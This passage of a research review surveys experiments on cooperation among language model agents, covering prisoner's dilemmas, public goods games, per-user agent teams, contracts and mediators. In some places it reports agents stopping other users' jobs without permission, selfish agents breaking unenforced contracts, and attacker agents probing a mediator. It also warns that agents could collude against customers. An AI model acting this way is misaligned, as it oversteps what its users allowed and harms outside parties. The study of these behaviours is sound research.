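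Smith and colleagues warn that these scores may reflect the particular entries more than language models in general. Several teams reported much higher scores during practice than in the final, which suggests they had fitted their scaffolding to the public scenarios. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced text unrelated to the task. A more capable model would probably make fewer such errors, but OpenSocialJax suggests that capability alone would not be enough, since its strongest model also ended up with bare orchards.

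## How language model agents behave when nothing enforces cooperation

Researchers have tested language models in many social dilemmas with no contracts, reputation records or fines, and the results seem to contradict one another. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found GPT-4 unforgiving and selfish. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) titled their paper on three other models *Nicer Than Humans*. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on one set of games and measured cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%.

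Much of the conflict between results comes from differences between the experiments. They used different generations of models, some ran one round and others many, and only some instructed the agent to maximize its own points. Cooperation rates also depend on the wording of the prompt, the size of the payoffs and the behavior of the other agents, since an agent that reciprocates will cooperate often with cooperators and rarely with defectors.

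### The early experiments

Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the two moves labeled by neutral letters. One partner defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others, but GPT-4 never cooperated with that partner again. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what this partner would do, it defected in every round, which earns the most against someone who never retaliates. When they told it only that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3.

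Fontana and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, and found them more cooperative overall than people in earlier experiments. Where conditions discouraged cooperation, most people defected throughout. The models mostly defected too, but they trusted the partner at first. Fontana and colleagues compare this to grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the partner defects and then never cooperating again. GPT-4 treated the partner who defected once in the same way. A player who follows this strategy can look nice in one experiment and harsh in another.

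Some models were more forgiving. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament against 240 established strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models did about as well as the best of these strategies, and sometimes better. They retaliated against defection but were also generous, and they detected changes in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds.

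In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues studied groups of agents rather than pairs using GovSim, a simulation in which agents repeatedly decide how much to take from a shared resource such as a fishery. The agents could talk, and *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) reports that successful communication was critical to their cooperation. Negotiation made up 62% of the dialogue. The OpenSocialJax agents, which stripped every orchard bare, could not talk to one another.

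### Model generation and the last round

Affonso's results show no consistent trend in cooperation from older to newer models. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the decline at OpenAI may be limited to its small models. For comparison, people cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

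The prompt told every model how many rounds there would be, usually ten. As the first section explained, players who know which round is the last have no selfish reason to cooperate in it. Three models show how differently this knowledge can affect play:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in round 1 | 99–100% | 86.9% | under 3% |
| Cooperation in round 10 | 56.9% | 0% | under 3% |
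| After the partner cooperated | 92.8% | 77.5% | 2.1% |
| After the partner defected | 4.5% | 2.8% | 1.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro mostly cooperates in the first round but mostly defects in the last. People usually cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round. Claude cooperates much more often than that, and Gemini less often. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but adds that the model may just not apply backward induction to these games.

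The bottom two rows of the table also show how much a cooperation rate depends on the partner. Suppose that an agent responds to its partner's last move as Claude Opus 4.6 does, and that the partner cooperates in a share q of the rounds. The agent's own cooperation rate, leaving aside the first round, is about

0.928q + 0.045(1 − q)

which is 84% if the partner cooperates nine times out of ten and 31% if it cooperates three times out of ten. GPT-5 Nano would stay near 2% in either case.

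In Affonso's comparison, nine of the larger models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the other 16, mostly cheaper models, also played each other. Affonso takes the gap in cooperation between Anthropic's small Haiku models (39–40%) and its larger models (69–71.5%) as a sign that cooperation grows with capability, but some of the gap could be due to the different opponents. The larger models also played each combination of game and opponent only once.

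### One round, and time to think

The models in CoopEval defected almost every time in one-shot games, where no later rounds give them a reason to cooperate. But one-shot play does not always lead to defection. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran each game 100 times and compared ordinary models with versions that reason at length before answering.

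| Ordinary model / reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |

In the first two families, the reasoning models cooperated much less than their non-reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated even without explicit reasoning, so models that lack it are not always cooperative. The models in each pair also differ in their training, which could explain part of the gap.

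Li and Shirado's experiment, which used only GPT-4o, avoids that problem. They had the model split the public goods decision into steps and work through them before choosing. Cooperation fell from 96% with no extra steps to 33% with fifteen. Asking GPT-4o to reconsider its first answer lowered cooperation by 58%. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and the last step in one example was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The decline may therefore come partly from a selfish goal in the steps rather than from careful thought itself.

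Free riding also earns a player the most points in Li and Shirado's game, because players got back only half of each unit they contributed. Reasoning helped the models find this dominant move.

Free riding can reduce an agent's earnings in a repeated game. Li and Shirado had groups of four agents play ten rounds, in every mixture of GPT-4o and o1. Groups made up only of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups made up only of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free riding on them, but GPT-4o cooperated less as the rounds went on. When each model made up half the group, cooperation ended below 50%.

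The prompt described future interactions as uncertain and did not state that the game would repeat, so the experiment shows what happens when agents treat each round as if it might be the last. It leaves open whether a reasoning model would see the value of reciprocity if it knew how likely another round was. In *The Memory Curse*, Mistral cooperated more after fine-tuning on explanations about future benefits, which suggests that what a model reasons about affects how much it cooperates.

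### Wording and payoff size

Many prompts do not specify an agent's goals, so the model has to supply them. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) asked GPT-4o to write strategies for a long repeated prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Mutual cooperation was worth 3 points a round. With the basic prompt, two neutral strategies earned 2.99 each, so the play GPT-4o wrote as neutral was close to full cooperation.

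The prompt also changed which strategy earned more against an aggressive opponent. With the basic prompt, an aggressive strategy earned 1.81 a round and a cooperative one 1.55. When GPT-4o first criticized and rewrote its strategies, the aggressive ones became more willing to cooperate, and an aggressive strategy then earned 2.20 and a cooperative one 2.53.

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should not affect a player who cares only about points. Defection is still dominant in a single round, and the threshold for cooperation in the repeated game, (T − R) / (T − P), stays the same because the multiplier cancels. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this with ten multipliers between 0.01 and 1,000.

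Their game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma about a criminal interrogation. The payoffs were penalties of 0, 2, 6 or 10 before multiplication, and each agent had to keep its total penalty low. Each model played against itself in five languages. The prompt gave each agent a persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The last two columns below give the cooperation rate with the cooperative persona minus the rate with the selfish one, in percentage points.

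| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across multipliers | Persona effect, multiplier 0.1 or less | Persona effect, multiplier 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37–45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44–68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68–87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40–49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27–91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were of ordinary size. The models changed in different directions, so their average moved by only 15 points, and reporting the average alone would have hidden most of the effect.

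With tiny penalties, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. Qwen and Grok did so at every penalty size. Han and colleagues do not know why. In an interrogation, "cooperative" may suggest a suspect who helps the police, which here means betraying the partner. That would not explain why Claude and Gemini showed the opposite pattern as the penalties grew. Models may process small decimals differently from whole numbers, which are more common in text.

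Within each model, the effect of payoff size varied about twofold between languages, and four of the five models were most sensitive to payoff size in English. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then told the agent to maximize its reward, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of language from the effect of a confusing instruction. The effect of payoff size within a language is more reliable, since the rest of the prompt did not change.

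### Paying a fair share regardless of the risk

A high cooperation rate can come from an agent that understands the dilemma or from one that splits every cost equally by default. To distinguish the two, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which cooperation sometimes wastes money.

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what is left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all the players' savings with probability p. An equal split of the target costs each player 20 and leaves 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. The group does better on average by paying when

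20 > 40(1 − p)

which means when p is above one half. At p = 0 a contribution helps nobody.

With the original prompt, four of the five models paid about 20 units at every risk level above zero. Grok usually paid much more and kept paying after the pool was full. Four of the five, including Grok, also paid when there was no risk. To test whether loaded words such as "disaster" caused the payments at zero risk, Huynh and colleagues replaced them with neutral ones, but most models still paid. They then kept the neutral wording and added that only the agent's own final payoff mattered.

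| Average contribution | No risk, original prompt | No risk, own payoff stated as goal | 10% risk, same goal | 90% risk, same goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the stated goal, Claude and Gemini no longer paid when the risk was zero, but they still paid the same at 10% risk as at 90%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna raised its contribution from a low amount to the full fair share as the risk rose. Paying the same at both risks does not prove a mistake, because a very cautious player might pay 20 to avoid even a small chance of losing everything, but caution cannot explain paying at zero risk.

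Huynh and colleagues also asked the models separately whether contributing 2 every round or contributing nothing earned more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount in the game, so ignorance alone doesn't explain their behavior.

The agents responded to one another to some extent. When an agent played with five scripted partners who never contributed, the group could not reach the target. Once the earlier rounds made this certain, Claude and Gemini almost stopped contributing, while Qwen contributed another 12 units on average. Small differences in habit could also decide whether a group reached the target. Gemini contributed exactly 2 units in nearly every round, which is just enough to reach the target if all six agents do it, but Qwen tended to contribute nothing in the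 last round. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, while groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

These were mostly cheap models that a company might run in large numbers, and the prompt did not show them the pool's running total, so some of the wasted payments may be arithmetic errors. Even so, in a test where copies of Gemini played each other, they would have succeeded every time, and the results would not have shown that they ignored the stakes.

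### Using agents in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. If language model agents behaved like people in social dilemmas, researchers could use them as practice partners for other learning agents, or test a policy on them before trying it on people. For either purpose, the agents would have to cooperate about as often as people do and also respond to changes in the same way.

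People cooperate much less when their partners keep changing, but some language models do not. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds in an earlier experiment. The people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with shuffled partners. Several models cooperated more than 80% of the time with shuffled partners. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round with both kinds of partner, and Llama 3.1 and Phi Mini cooperated more with shuffled partners than with a fixed one.

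The gap is large, but the comparison is rough. Each model appears to have played only one run of 100 rounds in each condition. In the shuffled condition, it played against an agent with no memory rather than a changing group of strangers. The partners' behavior also differed. Qwen earned 300 points in 100 rounds, and mutual cooperation earned 3 points a round, so its partner must have cooperated every time, while the people in the shuffled condition met defectors most of the time. Qwen's perfect record therefore doesn't show how it would have treated a defector.

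An agent that trained with such a partner would face the same uncertainty. It would learn that exploitation pays if the partner always cooperates, or learn never to make a mistake if the partner follows grim trigger. Neither lesson would prepare it well for people, who differ from one another and often give a partner a second chance.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compared nine open models with a large experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma on a network. The selected model reproduced the early decline in cooperation and its later stabilization, but its match with the human data was uneven at finer levels of behaviour. Such a model can be good enough to predict group totals and still mislead a learning agent, which has to deal with individuals.

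When simulated agents are used to test a policy, their reaction to incentives matters most. In the original human version of the collective-risk game, half the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%. If an official used Claude Haiku or Gemini Flash-Lite to simulate a warning about high risk, the warning would appear to have almost no effect on contributions, because these agents contribute about the same amount at high and low risk.

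*Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas* (2026) reports a more optimistic result. It simulates three companies that can spend capital on reducing climate risk, and five investors who choose among them. Every company benefits from lower risk, so each is tempted to leave the spending to the others. Companies run by GPT-4.1 or o4-mini spent far more than selfish reinforcement learning agents, and also more than a central planner that maximized the system's total profit.

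Poor arithmetic and the prompt's references to climate each caused part of this overspending. Spending fell when the researchers gave the agents a table of costs and benefits, and also when they removed every reference to climate, but in both cases it stayed above the planner's level. The researchers argue that the agents nonetheless behaved more like people than the selfish learners did. But their human evidence is one trial with three participants, too little to establish how people usually play this game.

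When the companies could talk before deciding, their spending on climate risk dropped sharply. More than half of their dialogue was about building alliances, and some companies proposed that nobody should spend anything. Communication had helped agents protect a shared resource in GovSim, but here companies spent partly to attract investors, so agreeing to spend less let them save money without losing investment to a rival. The companies were cooperating with each other, but such an agreement leaves everyone else with a higher climate risk.

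### One agent for each user

Most of these games reduce cooperation to one number or one choice. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead tests agents on everyday tasks in which several users need the same limited resource. It compares a single agent that serves all the users, called a coordinator, with a team in which each user has their own agent and the agents can send messages.

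The tasks included sharing a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs, merging code before a deadline, and finding urgent appointments in a full clinic. The table gives the value each arrangement achieved as a percentage of the best possible. For the clinic, it instead gives the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. In the clinic cases shown, information about a patient arrived over several calls.

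| Task | Claude Opus 5: coordinator / team | Claude Sonnet 5: coordinator / team |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Merging code | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| Clinic | 85% / 70% | 60% / 45% |

In a fourth task, groups placed a shared food order or made a booking, and one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the team did.

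The agents often do not seem to act selfishly, so a social dilemma may not fully explain the results, even though each agent has a reason to favour its own user that a single agent serving everyone would lack. In the clinic, Sonnet's agents tended to offer an urgent patient a waiting list or general advice, and Opus's agents often booked a later day. They were reluctant to move a routine appointment, even though the task required moving it and rebooking the other patient. An agent that pushed harder for its own patient would have raised the group's score.

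Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call. With these instructions, the Opus team's success rate across all the clinic cases rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator had reached 84.3% without the instructions. Each agent still served a different patient, so separate interests cannot have caused most of the original shortfall.

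The group orders failed largely because of poor communication. The user's special request reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had often not read the message before it paid. The researchers reran failed Opus cases with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. The agent then honoured the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% in reruns without the rule.

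The computing budget comes closest to a commons, but overuse was not the main problem there either. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet agents took some action, compared with only 10% in teams of sixteen. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs they never finished. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same task without it, because the score counted the total value of finished jobs and not whether each user had agreed.

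Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the results for every team size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight scored higher than the coordinator. This works inside one laboratory, where someone can appoint the lead and the users will accept its ranking. When agents belong to strangers, there may be no one who can appoint a lead.

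## Repetition, mediators and contracts among language model agents

Agents with different owners may have no lead or planner above them, but they can still make agreements that change what each of them earns. In an early test, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (*Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, 2023) had language model agents negotiate contracts in the video game Minecraft. The agents agreed on terms in plain language, then revised their behaviour over several attempts, with feedback from a judge that ruled on the contract.

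In one scenario, two agents called Gizmo and Glitch mined iron and diamonds. The iron was worth 48 emeralds to Gizmo and the diamonds 30 to Glitch, so they agreed that each would mine one of the two and that Gizmo would pay Glitch at the end. They proposed payments of 10, 14 and 9 emeralds before settling on 11, which left Gizmo with 37 and Glitch with 41. A payment of 9 would have given them equal totals. Glitch had asked for 14 because it forgot to subtract the payment from Gizmo's total, and then for 11, arguing that diamonds are harder to mine. With the contract, the pair reached the highest combined total, which they had missed without one, but the split depended on who bargained better.

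Contracts also helped in a Minecraft version of Cleanup, where keeping jobs fixed worked better than regularly swapping them. Yocum and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They adapted the method that Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell developed for reinforcement learning agents in *Get It in Writing* (2022).

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Get It Cooperating*, gave GPT-4 agents an easier task, fixing the form of the contract and letting the agents choose only the size of the payment. In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs were cooperating after about one round. In a public goods game, groups reached full contributions in 80% of runs, but in one run an agent refused every contract and the others soon copied it. In Harvest, apples lasted 18 rounds instead of 13, and total rewards rose by a third. When the agents could also choose whom to contract with and for how long, they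 did worse.

### A contract in the running example

Suppose both players sign a contract that makes anyone who defects against a cooperator pay that cooperator t.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| **A defects** | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. Against a defector, A gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If t is greater than 1, cooperation is better in both cases, so the contract removes both greed and fear. With t = 1.5, for example, a lone defector and the cooperator each end up with 1.5.

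An agent trained with a high fixed weight on its partner's payoff also cooperates in both cases, but it earns 0 against a defector. The contract compensates the cooperator because it also changes the defector's payoff. Neither player has to remember anything or judge the other's character. The payment can be 1, half the tax a planner would need, because the defector gets none of it back.

Players who write such a contract are designing rewards for themselves. The same language model both shapes the rewards and plays the game, which combines the two uses that Mu and colleagues proposed. The contract's author has a stake in its terms and, unlike a planner with a subsidy, can move points between players but not add any. The contract takes effect only if every player signs, which matters because one-sided promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a result that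 Tewolde and colleagues take from the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie.

### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator is a third party that chooses actions for the players who delegate to it. Its plan is public, and players can still act for themselves. A navigation system does something similar when it coordinates the routes of the drivers who follow it.

For the running example, a good mediator cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. A's payoffs are then:

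| | B delegates | B cooperates independently | B defects independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A cooperates independently** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A defects independently** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives and is the best choice if B also delegates, so it weakly dominates them. The mediator makes each player's cooperation conditional on the other's within a single round, without any payments. A mediator that cooperates even when only one player delegates is useless, because delegating to it is the same as cooperating unconditionally.

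### Six models and four games

Tewolde and colleagues compared these mechanisms with repetition and with records of past play in CoopEval. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. They counted the two versions of Gemini as separate models, which made six. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and three-player public goods game from the first section, and two others:

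- In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. If not, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Naming 4 against a 5 earns 6, so each player wants to undercut the other, and rational players end up at 2.
- In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest more with a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if the first invests and the second shares, and 4 if neither does. A partner who keeps the returns from a full investment gets 20.

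The researchers left out the names of the games and labelled the actions neutrally. They told each agent to maximize its own points.

With repetition, the same players continued to another round with probability 0.8 and saw the last three rounds. With records, partners changed at random each round. A shorter record showed what a new partner had done in the last three rounds, and a longer one also showed what that partner's previous partners had done before.

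To choose a mediator or contract, every agent wrote a proposal and then voted for any number of the proposals. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. A mediator proposal listed the action to take for each number of delegating players. A contract proposal set a payment for each action, and the winning contract took effect only if all players accepted it.

Models met in every possible combination, three times each, except in the games with records, where players had to keep changing partners. The experiment included more than 50,000 decisions.

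### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues also proved that the mechanisms can support cooperation between selfish players. If every player prefers an outcome to some Nash equilibrium of the original game (mutual defection, for example), then each mechanism has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply from any point in the game onwards, so nobody relies on a threat that it would be irrational to carry out. For repetition and the longer records, the result also requires a high enough δ.

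The proofs extend grim trigger to the other mechanisms. With a mediator, every player proposes the good design, votes only for that design, and defects if another design wins. With a contract, a cooperator collects from each other player a sum larger than any player could gain by defecting. With records, players start out labelled good and become bad only by defecting when all their partners are good, so they can punish a bad player by defecting and keep their good label.

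Working out those labels requires the full, longer record. The experiments showed only three rounds. For that case, the researchers prove a weaker result, which allows threats that nobody would want to carry out.

As in the repeated game, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because if everyone else rejects the contract and defects, no player can change the outcome by signing alone. Christoffersen and colleagues proved the stronger result that, in their version of contracting, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is best for the group if the choice of contracts is rich enough. Tewolde and colleagues point out that such contracts can divide the gains very unequally. Their own theorem covers only outcomes that improve on the equilibrium for everyone, and there may be no such outcome if a player already does well without cooperating.

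### How much each mechanism helped

The table shows average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
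| Longer records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Shorter records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best on average, but most of their lead over mediators came from the public goods game. If a mediator defects unless all three players delegate, one player who stays out ends cooperation for the other two. Contracts need everyone's agreement too, but the models signed them more reliably than they delegated to mediators. In the prisoner's dilemma, repeating the game did almost as well as contracts or mediators.

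The models most often justified their choices by their own payoff and by what rational opponents would do, according to a language model that classified their reasoning. This fits the purpose of the mechanisms, which is to make cooperation benefit a purely self-interested agent.

Players can receive very unequal payoffs even when the average is high. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it could have earned from mutual cooperation, because other players paid it, while Claude scored 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have kept if nobody had contributed, although its results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts when its partners include occasional defectors.

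### When better-earning models spread

The simulation imagines a society whose members switch to models that earn more. All six models start with equal shares. At each of 1,000 steps, every model's share grows or shrinks according to

new share ∝ old share · e^(0.1 · payoff)

where the payoff is the model's average against the current population. A model that earns one point more than another gains about 11% on it at each step.

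Without a mechanism, this selection eliminates cooperators. GPT-4o, which still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, loses to the defectors, and welfare falls from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the models that cooperate successfully earn the most from one another, so they spread while the others disappear. Willis and colleagues found the opposite in large groups, where imitation spread selfish strategies because nothing made cooperation advantageous.

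The final scores of about 1 are for the models that survive. GPT-4o would earn only 0.25 in the final population with a mediator and 0.37 with contracts. Only the models' shares of the population change, not the models themselves. No one designs a new agent to exploit the survivors, as a competitor with money at stake might.

### Why records did so little

In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma with records, the models other than Gemini free rode or undercut their partners 50–100% of the time in the first round, before anyone had a record. Those defections then appeared in the records that later partners saw. Agents defected 80–100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

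Tewolde and colleagues suggest that when partners keep changing, free riding is easier to get away with and a few defectors can spoil cooperation for everybody. Under records, the agents mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions in 58% of their decisions, more than under any other mechanism. They never gave reciprocity as a reason, though they occasionally did when the same players met again.

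Average welfare was lower with the longer records (0.23) than with the shorter ones (0.32), even though the longer records can be used to distinguish a punisher from a cheat. Tewolde and colleagues connect this with evidence that people also prefer simple rules for judging reputation.

The finding is less general than the averages suggest. About two thirds of the gap comes from the Trust Game, and in further tests of the prisoner's dilemma, the longer records did better in only two of five combinations of δ and the number of rounds shown. Showing two rounds instead of three raised cooperation with both kinds of record, which Tewolde and colleagues link to the trouble with long histories that Liu and colleagues documented in *The Memory Curse*. However, showing four rounds did not lower cooperation further. Cooperation was also higher at δ = 0.7 than at 0.8, although a shorter expected future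 should make a good record less valuable. Changing δ or the number of rounds shown had little effect on the results for repetition.

### How well the agents wrote the rules

One good proposal can be enough for the whole group, so a mechanism can work even if some players design badly. Cooperation was at least weakly dominant under 94% of the proposed contracts in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. The Trust Game was harder. To stop the second player from keeping the returns of a full investment, a contract has to take at least 10 points from a player who does so, compared with 1 in the running example. Claude's contracts did this 83% of the time, compared with 50–67% for the other models.

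In the prisoner's dilemma and the Trust Game, 80–89% of mediator proposals made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, mainly because of designs by GPT-4o, Qwen and GPT-5.2.

GPT-4o and Qwen also often failed to use a good mediator once the group had chosen one. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that delegating was the dominant choice, but still chose at random between actions to "stay unpredictable". In Stag Hunt, contracts hardly helped these two models, which both averaged about 3.5 points out of 5, roughly what they had earned without a mechanism. If an agreement requires everyone to calculate its consequences, one participant who calculates badly can limit how useful it is.

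### Contracts with gaps

In CoopEval, a contract can list every action in the game. Most real agreements leave something out, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave when a contract does. Two players crossed a small board and had to give up a coloured chip for every square. Each had mostly one colour, so they could promise to supply chips for some of each other's moves. Without a contract, they failed to honour 32% of these promises on average.

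The researchers tried three kinds of contract. In a code contract, a language model turned the negotiated terms into code, and the game then transferred the chips automatically. In a natural-language contract, a judge model reread the negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreed terms covered that move. A points contract transferred part of a player's final score, instead of chips, to the other player once the first player had reached the goal. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a code contract and 46% with a natural-language contract.

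Code and natural-language contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game, although the players needed four. The players had to trade for the rest, but those with natural-language contracts proposed less than half as many trades as those with code contracts. In 94% of the cases where they turned down a trade, they said the contract already covered what they needed. A contract can therefore lower cooperation if the players overestimate what it covers.

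On boards where only one player needed help, code contracts raised that player's reward by 68%, but the stronger player had no significant gain. The stronger player could do better with points contracts, where take-it-or-leave-it offers got it an average of 7.4 points more than it gave. Each of the six models in the experiment played against a copy of itself, and most played each board only once per contract type.

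Contracts cannot prevent some welfare losses because nobody can verify the relevant fact. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, prove that selfish play loses some welfare when a contract must treat situations alike even though they call for different actions. The proof assumes that, in some of these situations, no available rule makes the best outcome an equilibrium, so it gives little evidence of how often such situations occur.

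Their experiment illustrates this problem with a larger prisoner's dilemma, in which players chose whether to cooperate and how much effort to put in, but contracts could refer only to the first choice. The table shows how close agent pairs from five models came to always reaching the best total outcome under each goal the researchers gave them.

| Goal in the prompt | Enforced contract | Unenforced contract | No contract |
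|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 39% | 10% | 0% |
| None given | 87% | 89% | 9% |
| Group's total payoff | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Selfish agents with enforced contracts cooperated 82% of the time, but often with low effort. When Huang and colleagues removed the choice of effort, the gap between selfish and group-minded agents under enforced contracts shrank from 60 points to 16, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers conclude that agents also need to care about one another. However, an agent that pursues the group's total can be exploited, and the researchers acknowledge that a single selfish agent can make cooperation among such agents collapse.

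The agents could also write poor contracts even when nothing was hidden. In a fishing game with a known rate of regrowth, they often set catch limits far below what the stock could sustain. Once a contract had become inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12% of the rounds in which they should have, so enforcement kept them bound to the inefficient terms.

### Enforcement and outsiders

Agents with no stated goal kept unenforced contracts about as well as enforced ones. Agents told to maximize their own payoff mostly did not keep unenforced contracts, and any owner can add that instruction. Contracts between strangers therefore need someone to hold the money or make the transfer. In CoopEval the software does this, and its mediator always follows the announced plan. Outside a simulation, a platform or court would have to fill these roles, and the players would have to trust it.

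*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested the mechanisms against agents that set out to cause harm. Eighteen agents built on DeepSeek-V3 traded three goods for 200 rounds. Each could produce one good but benefited only from the other two, and could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. Of the eight conditions, mediation held up best as the researchers added up to 16 hostile agents. The researchers then rewrote the attackers' instructions six times to find weaknesses in mediation. The most damaging attack reduced the honest agents' gains by 13.3%, but trade continued. The study tested only one model and a mediator that attackers could not bribe or disable.

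The contract in the running example works because a point is worth the same to both players, but not every payment has this property. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item with sentimental value, which is worth less to the recipient than to the giver. Repetition and mediation do not need payments, so they may suit more situations than contracts, even though contracts scored higher.

Tewolde and colleagues also warn that agents can use these mechanisms to collude. The two competing firms described earlier could sign a contract that fines either one for undercutting the monopoly price. This would solve their dilemma at the expense of their customers, who would have no vote on the contract.

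None of these experiments included human players. People might refuse a contract that raises their payoff if it leaves an AI agent with most of the gain, just as they often refuse low offers in the Ultimatum Game.

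## Whether people cooperate with language model partners or exploit them

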